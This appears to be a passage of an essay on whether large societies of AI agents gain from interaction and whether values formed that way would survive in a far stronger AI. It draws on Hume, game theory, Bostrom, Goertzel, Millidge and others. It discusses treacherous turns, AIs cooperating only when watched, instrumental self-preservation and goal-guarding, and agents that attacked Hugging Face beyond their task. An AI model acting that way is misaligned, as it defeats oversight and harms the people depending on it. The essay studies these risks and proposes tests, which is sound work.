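Interaction should help agents most with tasks like searching a million lines of code for security flaws. Agents can read different files, any of them can test a suspected flaw, and one that learns how the program stores passwords can tell the others where to look next. Interaction should help much less with forecasting an election. Most agents will have read the same polls, nobody can check the answer before the election, and agents that discuss their forecasts early may just copy one another. It would be better to collect their forecasts separately and average them. Discussion may do more harm than good in a long chain of reasoning where each step requires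 all of the previous one.

An experiment to find out whether large societies of agents add anything beyond computation would compare three arrangements with the same total budget, including the tokens agents spend on reading messages:

1. One agent works alone for as long as the budget lasts.
2. Many agents work separately, and a program picks out any correct solution.
3. The same number of agents work together with messages and shared notes.

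The problems would have to be new, so that no model had seen the answers in training, and possible to check automatically. Suppose the single agent solves 40 problems out of 100, the separate agents solve 55, and the society solves 60. The collaboration gain is then 60/55, or about 1.09. Comparing the society with the single agent instead would give 1.5, but most of that improvement came from using more agents, without any collaboration. Researchers would then repeat the experiment with ten, a hundred, a thousand and more agents to see whether the gain grows, levels off or disappears. They should also compare copies of one model with a mixture of models, because agents that make different mistakes have more to gain from talking to each other.

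Researchers would have to leave the single agent out of the larger trials, because at the scale of OpenAI's effort it would still be working in the 2120s. But separate agents can work in parallel at any scale, so researchers could compare ten thousand agents that talk to each other with ten thousand that don't.

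## Would the resulting values be good, and would a powerful AI keep them?

Even if ten thousand agents that talk to each other solve more problems than ten thousand that don't, we can't infer from this whether they will use their solutions well. Interaction can produce standards of conduct, but it is less clear that a standard deserves respect because it arose that way, or that an AI much stronger than everyone else would keep respecting it.

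### A custom that lasted for centuries

Chinese mothers usually began to bind a daughter's feet when she was about five to eight. They folded the smaller toes under the sole and tightened the bandages until bones broke, and many women could never again walk far without pain. Yet the custom lasted most of a thousand years, as mothers passed it on and neighbours mocked girls with big feet.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality begin by describing how things are and then suddenly start saying how they ought to be, without explaining the step. A defence of foot-binding might take the same step:

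1. Nearly every respectable family binds its daughters' feet and expects other families to do so.
2. So this family ought to bind its daughter's feet.

The second statement doesn't follow from the first. It would follow if families ought to do whatever others expect of them, but that premise is another "ought", and a bad one. Even if people came to accept it by interacting, we can still ask whether they were right to, so the original problem remains.

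A norm's social origin doesn't count against it either. The pledges that helped end foot-binding also came from families dealing with each other. Hume thought the rules of property arose by convention, much as two men in a boat come to row together, but that we approve of the rules because they are useful to everyone.

### Agreement under fair conditions

Some philosophers, called constructivists, think the right kind of interaction can justify values as well as explain them. Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it and its foreseeable consequences in a free discussion. Anyone with something relevant to say may join that discussion and question any claim, and people may win only by having the better argument. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably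 reject as a basis for general agreement.

Foot-binding fails both tests. The girls had no say in it, and a girl could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. She faced years of pain, while under a ban her future husband's family would have lost only a sign of good breeding, which they could have replaced. Many mothers who remembered their own pain still bound their daughters' feet, but they agreed to the custom only because everyone else followed it. Constructivists can therefore condemn a norm that a whole society accepts.

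They can do this because they have added an "ought" of their own. "Free", "fair" and "reasonable" are already terms of approval, and these conditions are what justify the outcome. If discussion on a network happened to meet them, we would have some reason to trust the outcome because the discussion was fair, not because a network produced it.

Habermas replies that anyone who seriously argues has already accepted the conditions. It would be absurd to say, "I convinced them all by locking up everyone who disagreed." That is true of people who want to convince others, but it doesn't show why someone who can get their way without arguing should argue.

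Another problem is that babies, animals and people not yet born can't join a discussion. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object on their behalf, but somebody must choose the trustee and decide who deserves one. Discussion on the internet also leaves out the more than two billion people who don't use it, so everyone online could freely agree to something very unfair to them.

### When the stronger party can manage alone

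In 1751 Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently but would owe them no justice, because justice arises between parties who need something from each other.

Bill Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, worries that we may become those creatures. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, follows Thomas Hobbes in treating ethics as a social contract that gets people who compete out of self-interest to cooperate. He thinks this contract has moved towards equality partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence, and that machines far more intelligent than us would end that equality of intelligence. Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, also expects people to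 modify their own brains, which could make humans unequal in intelligence too.

Game theory shows more exactly how inequality threatens cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. For one of them, let:

- *R* be the reward it gets when both cooperate
- *T* be the temptation, which it gets by cheating a partner who cooperates
- *P* be what it gets when neither cooperates
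- *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next dealing compared with the present one.

*T* is larger than *R*, and *R* is normally larger than *P*. A party that cooperates with a cheat does worst, so in a single dealing a party always does better by cheating. But suppose the two parties meet repeatedly, and the other party cooperates until someone cheats it, then never cooperates again.

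1. Cooperating every time is worth *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + …, which equals *R*/(1 − *d*).
2. Cheating now brings *T* once and *P* every time afterwards, which is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if *R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives *R* ≥ *T* − *dT* + *dP*, or *d*(*T* − *P*) ≥ *T* − *R*.
5. So cooperation lasts only if *d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

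With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the party must give the next dealing at least half the weight of this one. If it becomes so strong that it does nearly as well without its partner, its *P* rises while *T* and *R* stay the same. We can also read *d* as the chance that the two will deal with each other again, and the last column of the table follows from that reading.

| What the strong party gets without cooperation (*P*) | Smallest *d* that sustains cooperation | Average number of dealings this implies |
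|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 or more | no weight below 1 is enough | none is enough |

Once *P* reaches 3, the strong party loses nothing when cooperation ends, so the threat of ending it has no force.

In 416 BC Athens ordered the small island of Melos to submit. According to Thucydides, the Melians argued that Athens should respect fairness because it might one day lose a war and need mercy itself. They were asking the Athenians to give more weight to the future. The Athenians took the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. About twelve years later Athens lost its war with Sparta, and its citizens were terrified that the Spartans would treat them the same way.

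Weaker parties can improve their position by acting together, because a cheat that nobody will deal with has a lower *P*. The formula also assumes that the strong party cares only about its own gains, whereas most parents feed their babies without calculating what they'll get in return. Suppose the strong party has a *P* of 3 but counts each point the weaker party gets as a fifth of a point of its own. If the weaker party gets 3 from cooperation, 1 without it and nothing when cheated, then *R* becomes 3.6, *P* becomes 3.2 and *T* stays at 5. The smallest sufficient *d* falls to 1.4/1.8, or about 0.78. A little concern for the weaker party can therefore sustain cooperation where self-interest can't, so it matters a lot whether a powerful AI would have any.

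### The largest nodes

Hibbard also reached the problem of machine power by thinking about the shape of networks. *Network Diameter and Emotional Values in the Global Brain* defines a network's diameter as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two members. In an irregular network of *N* members with *k* links each, the diameter is roughly log *N* / log *k*. Larger mammals have more connections per neuron, which keeps the diameter at about 2.6 in both mice and whales. Hibbard thinks short paths matter because feedback has to reach a neuron while the neuron can still learn from it.

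People can't add links so easily. Hibbard estimates that each of us can know only about 200 others well. For eight billion people, that gives a diameter of about 4.3. Everyone would have to know about 6,400 people to bring it down to 2.6. But if one machine talked to everybody, any two people would be two steps apart. Hibbard concludes that the largest nodes of a growing global brain must be machines, and that their size will give them more influence over its values than people have.

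The comparison with brains is not conclusive because, as Hibbard admits, people can remember what they did while they wait for feedback, so a society can probably manage with longer paths. But his conclusion about influence doesn't depend on the comparison. Some chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users, and a chatbot that is slightly biased towards a certain idea of fairness can push all its users the same way.

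Heylighen expects the network to organise itself so that it comes to serve everyone. Hibbard thinks people must design the machines' values and sees this as an opportunity, because designers can leave out the selfishness that evolution gave us. He wants machines to value human happiness, and warns that companies and governments will be tempted to build selfish machines instead.

Such values are hard to write down. Hibbard wants machines to help the least happy people first, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would look after the worst off. But a machine might then kill someone whose misery it couldn't relieve, so Hibbard proposes counting the dead as maximally unhappy. Taken literally, this means that once anybody dies, the least happy person is always someone the machine can't help, and the principle no longer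 gives it a reason to help the living. A designer who noticed this could add another rule, so the danger lies in mistakes that nobody notices.

### A clever machine with the wrong goal

Yudkowsky had found a different mistake in an earlier version of Hibbard's plan, in which machines would value happiness as it appears in people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy this value. The AI would appear to work well until it had the power to replace us with the mannequins.

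Hibbard answered in 2005 that superintelligent machines would recognise people and their happiness better than we do. They probably would, but a machine that can recognise happiness won't necessarily try to promote it. If training has given a machine the goal of producing smiles, it may make smiling mannequins even though it can tell that they feel nothing.

Yudkowsky claims more generally that value is fragile, because human values have many parts and a future that lacks just one of them might be almost worthless. For example, a mind that never got bored but shared all our other values might find the best possible experience and repeat it for ever. Bostrom shows how simple instructions can fail in a similar way. An AI asked to make us smile might paralyse our faces into a grin. If its makers forbade it to interfere with our facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls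 them.

Even if a very intelligent machine saw that this wasn't what anyone meant, it might not act differently. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis explains why. It holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill in finding means to an end, could in principle go with almost any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* points out that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to hold back because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. Understanding its victims completely would improve the bomb's beliefs about them, but might not change its aim. Hume found a gap between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be, and the same gap exists within a mind between knowing what people value and valuing it.

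Some moral realists disagree, because they think anyone who really understood why an act was wrong would feel at least some reluctance to do it. Con men are evidence against this, since a skilled one may understand a lonely widow's hopes better than her children do. A realist can reply that the con man doesn't fully understand the wrong he is doing her, but it is hard to say what he lacks apart from caring about it.

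In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard argues that machines much more intelligent than us should be able to learn what we value, as people who have been close for a long time learn each other's values. Language models have largely confirmed this, since they can explain in detail why people value honesty or privacy. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were going beyond their task and did it anyway.

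Bostrom adds that AI systems with very different final goals would share some aims. An AI will usually be more likely to get what it wants if it stays in operation, keeps its goals and acquires resources. While it is weak, it also has reason to cooperate with people, but it may stop cooperating when it no longer needs them, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. The same would happen in the repeated game with any selfish party whose *P* keeps rising. We therefore can't tell from a weak AI's years of good behaviour whether it cares about us.

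### Goals that grow with the mind

Goertzel (2015), in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with the same title, replies that something possible in principle may still be extremely unlikely. His example is that your head could, in principle, reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. He asks which goals real AI systems will probably have, and points out that people will build, teach and live with these systems, not pick them at random from all possible minds.

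In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel proposes two theses. The Value Learning Thesis is that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it those values through experience as it approaches human intelligence. The Value Evolution Thesis is that an AI that starts with such values and repeatedly modifies itself will end up with roughly the values people would have if they kept increasing their own intelligence.

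Goertzel is right that the orthogonality thesis doesn't show that a dangerous AI is likely. But it does show that one is possible, which is enough to answer people who think intelligence guarantees good values. He is less convincing when he says a superintelligent mind would hardly pursue anything as stupid as turning the universe into paperclips, Bostrom's best-known example. The goal is stupid by our standards, which the machine may lack, and people also apply great intelligence to goals that can look pointless, such as winning at chess.

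His most original argument is that AI systems that guard their goals may lose to those that don't, because insisting on successors with the same goals leaves them fewer designs to choose from. This is a good reason to doubt that every advanced AI would protect its goals, but it isn't very comforting, because an AI that doesn't protect its goals won't protect kind ones either. Goertzel himself thinks an AI that is free to modify itself will probably abandon the goals it started with.

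He prefers the theory that Weinbaum and Veitas, who worked at the Global Brain Institute, present in *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). A common definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this definition takes the goals for granted, whereas intelligence is already involved when goals and problems first take shape. They define open-ended intelligence as a process in which many different agents gradually coordinate and form larger individuals, as cells form animals.

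This process also produces values, which may conflict at first. For example, sellers in different parts of a large market charge different prices for the same thing until news spreads and the prices converge. Once a value is stable, it becomes part of what an agent is, like a steady body temperature. Weinbaum told Goertzel that goals and competence "co-evolve and co-determine each other", and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore deeply flawed.

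Children's goals and skills do develop together. A girl who loves trains at four may love physics at fourteen, partly because she can now understand it. But a pickpocket's goals and skills also develop together, and his goals don't necessarily improve. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves note that a cancerous cell can be as stable as a healthy one. They would measure open-ended intelligence by combining how well a group's members fit together with how many different things the group can do, and a drug cartel might do very well on both.

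Weinbaum and Veitas say agents can overcome their incompatibility only if each affects the other, directly or indirectly. If A changes B's behaviour but B has no effect on A, no lasting pattern develops between them. Their theory therefore gives us reason to expect people to share values with AI systems that still respond to them, but not with an AI that has become too strong to need to. The repeated game has the same limit, but Weinbaum and Veitas reach it without assuming that anyone is selfish.

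### Kindness from competition

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked what would happen to human values among trillions of competing AIs. He argues that competition produced human values, in response to the common fear that it would eliminate everything that doesn't help a system win. Like Heylighen, he thinks cooperative groups tend to win, so evolution favoured affection and the anger that makes people punish cheats. Societies then turned these feelings into principles they could teach, such as justice and honour. Competition also doesn't make everything the same, because when one species becomes very successful, others evolve to counter it. This is one reason the ocean contains many kinds of plankton instead of one unbeatable kind.

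But he expects recognisably human values to develop only under certain conditions, several of which AI could remove:

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can unite against a bully | One system could become stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains from cooperation | Each side has something to offer | Systems with single, opposed goals would have little to trade |
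| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AI systems may remember better than people do |
| Cheating is possible | Honesty and trust have a purpose | Systems that read each other's thoughts might not need either |
| Limited calculation | Simple rules such as "don't steal" save effort | A system could work out each time whether stealing would pay |
| Separate individuals | Each must deal with others | Systems could merge or copy themselves |

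The last change may be the most serious. Millidge observes that a pharaoh who wanted to conquer new land had to send a general, who might rebel, and then officials, who might keep the taxes. Such problems have limited the size of empires. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. It would then need fewer allies, and so have less use for the virtues that keep allies together.

Merging raises a similar problem. Suppose one AI wants to cover a valley with solar panels and another wants to fill it with data centres. Merging into a single system that does half of each might suit them both better than fighting, but the farmers who live in the valley would have no part in the bargain. Millidge thinks a merged mind's values would have to appeal to the minds that join it. That would protect the farmers only if the AIs gained something by letting them join.

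The row on calculation is also troubling. A village shopkeeper may be honest because her customers will come back, while a trader at a railway station overcharges travellers he will never see again. If values are only rules of thumb for getting on with others, a system that calculates well enough will be honest only when honesty benefits it. Evolution seems to have given people more than such rules, since many of us look after old friends who can no longer do anything for us. Nobody has shown that competition among AI systems would have the same effect.

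Values that develop among AI systems may also cover only those systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with each other, as Millidge would expect, but their cooperation did not protect the company.

Millidge recommends giving as many AI systems as possible at least some of our values, so that they can unite against any that don't share them. He says there is "a big gap" between being stronger than anybody else and being stronger than everybody together. The recommendation is sensible because a coalition can lower a bully's *P*. But it works only if the coalition's members don't all have the same flaw, which they may well have if most of them are copies of a few models.

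### A garden on a starship

In October 2025, Audrey Tang and the AI safety researcher known as plex debated whether cooperation between people and much stronger AI systems could last. The SayIt archive published the transcript. One of their examples was the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, enormous AIs that run starships and enjoy having people aboard.

In plex's view, if the Minds competed for power, those that used fewer resources to look after people would gradually beat those that used more. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 people would only lead the Minds to keep them with as few resources as possible. Tang compared this to someone who has to keep a garden and fills it with plastic plants. The novels end happily, according to plex, because the Minds share a commitment to people and would unite against any Mind that broke it.

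Tang hopes for a closer union, like the one between our cells and their mitochondria, which were once free-living bacteria. The comparison seems to support plex's view that people will become an unnecessary appendage. Our cells keep their mitochondria because they need the energy, but an AI that could run its own power stations would not need us for energy.

Tang's more promising idea is to build local AI stewards, called Kamis after the spirits of Japanese tradition, that would each care only for their own community. Working out what would be good for one village is much easier than doing so for all of humanity. In reply, plex argues that capable systems tend to extend their influence, that companies will earn more from systems without limits, and that steps that look good to each community may add up to something terrible. This last worry resembles gradual disempowerment.

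Tang points out that the world gave up Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer, and that governments agreed to this before alternatives were viable on a large scale. According to plex, replacing Freon didn't cost much, and nobody has ever held back a technology as important as AI. Freon production is also easier to detect than an AI system. In 2018 researchers noticed from air measurements that someone was producing a banned gas of this type, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. An AI system in a data centre is more like a secret laboratory than a gas in the atmosphere, which supports plex's claim that an unbounded system is much easier to hide than to detect.

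Tang and plex both want a stable authority above the competing systems to prevent the worst outcomes, and both think people should learn to align today's recommendation algorithms before moving on to stronger systems. Tang thinks communities can build up to such an authority step by step, but plex thinks it also requires a theory of alignment that still holds when the systems are far more capable than we are.

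### Testing whether concern survives power

Evidence can show whether a norm meets the constructivists' conditions, though no experiment can show that a norm is good because people follow it. We can find out who helped to form the norm, who bears its burdens, and whether people still accept it once they can safely refuse. Many families refused foot-binding once the pledges against it let them do so safely.

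An experiment could help show whether AI agents care about weaker partners or only need them. Researchers could have agents play the repeated game with an 80 percent chance of another round each time, keep *T* at 5 and *R* at 3, and slowly raise the stronger agent's *P*. A selfish agent that calculates well should stop cooperating when *P* passes 2.5. If agents raised among people and other agents kept cooperating even when *P* reached 3, while equally capable agents trained alone stopped, that would favour Goertzel and Weinbaum. If both kinds stopped at 2.5, or cooperated only when they thought someone was watching, that would favour Bostrom. An agent might also cooperate because it suspected a test, so researchers would need a way to check what it believed.

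Goertzel suggests studying treacherous turns in less capable systems too, including whether they are rarer when an AI has a close relationship with its makers. His Value Evolution Thesis is harder to test. Researchers could have each model train its successor, then see how the tenth model treats strangers and whether it keeps promises. But the thesis compares AI systems with people who have greatly increased their own intelligence, and no such people exist yet.

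Some evidence already suggests that values are fragile. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI optimised a language model's answers to score well on a learned copy of a scoring standard. The score on the copy kept rising, while the score on the original rose at first and then fell. The original was itself a model used in place of human judges, and the fall was smaller with larger copies. If better copies eliminated the fall even under very strong optimisation, Yudkowsky's argument would be much weaker.

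Our treatment of animals, which can't bargain with us, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. In 1822 the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, even though cattle couldn't retaliate. But people now kill roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, and many pigs spend months in crates too narrow to turn around in. Dogs are probably no cleverer than pigs, yet many sleep on their owners' beds. Living with a weaker creature does seem to make people kinder to it, as Goertzel would hope, but that kindness doesn't necessarily extend to similar animals, since most dog owners still eat pork.
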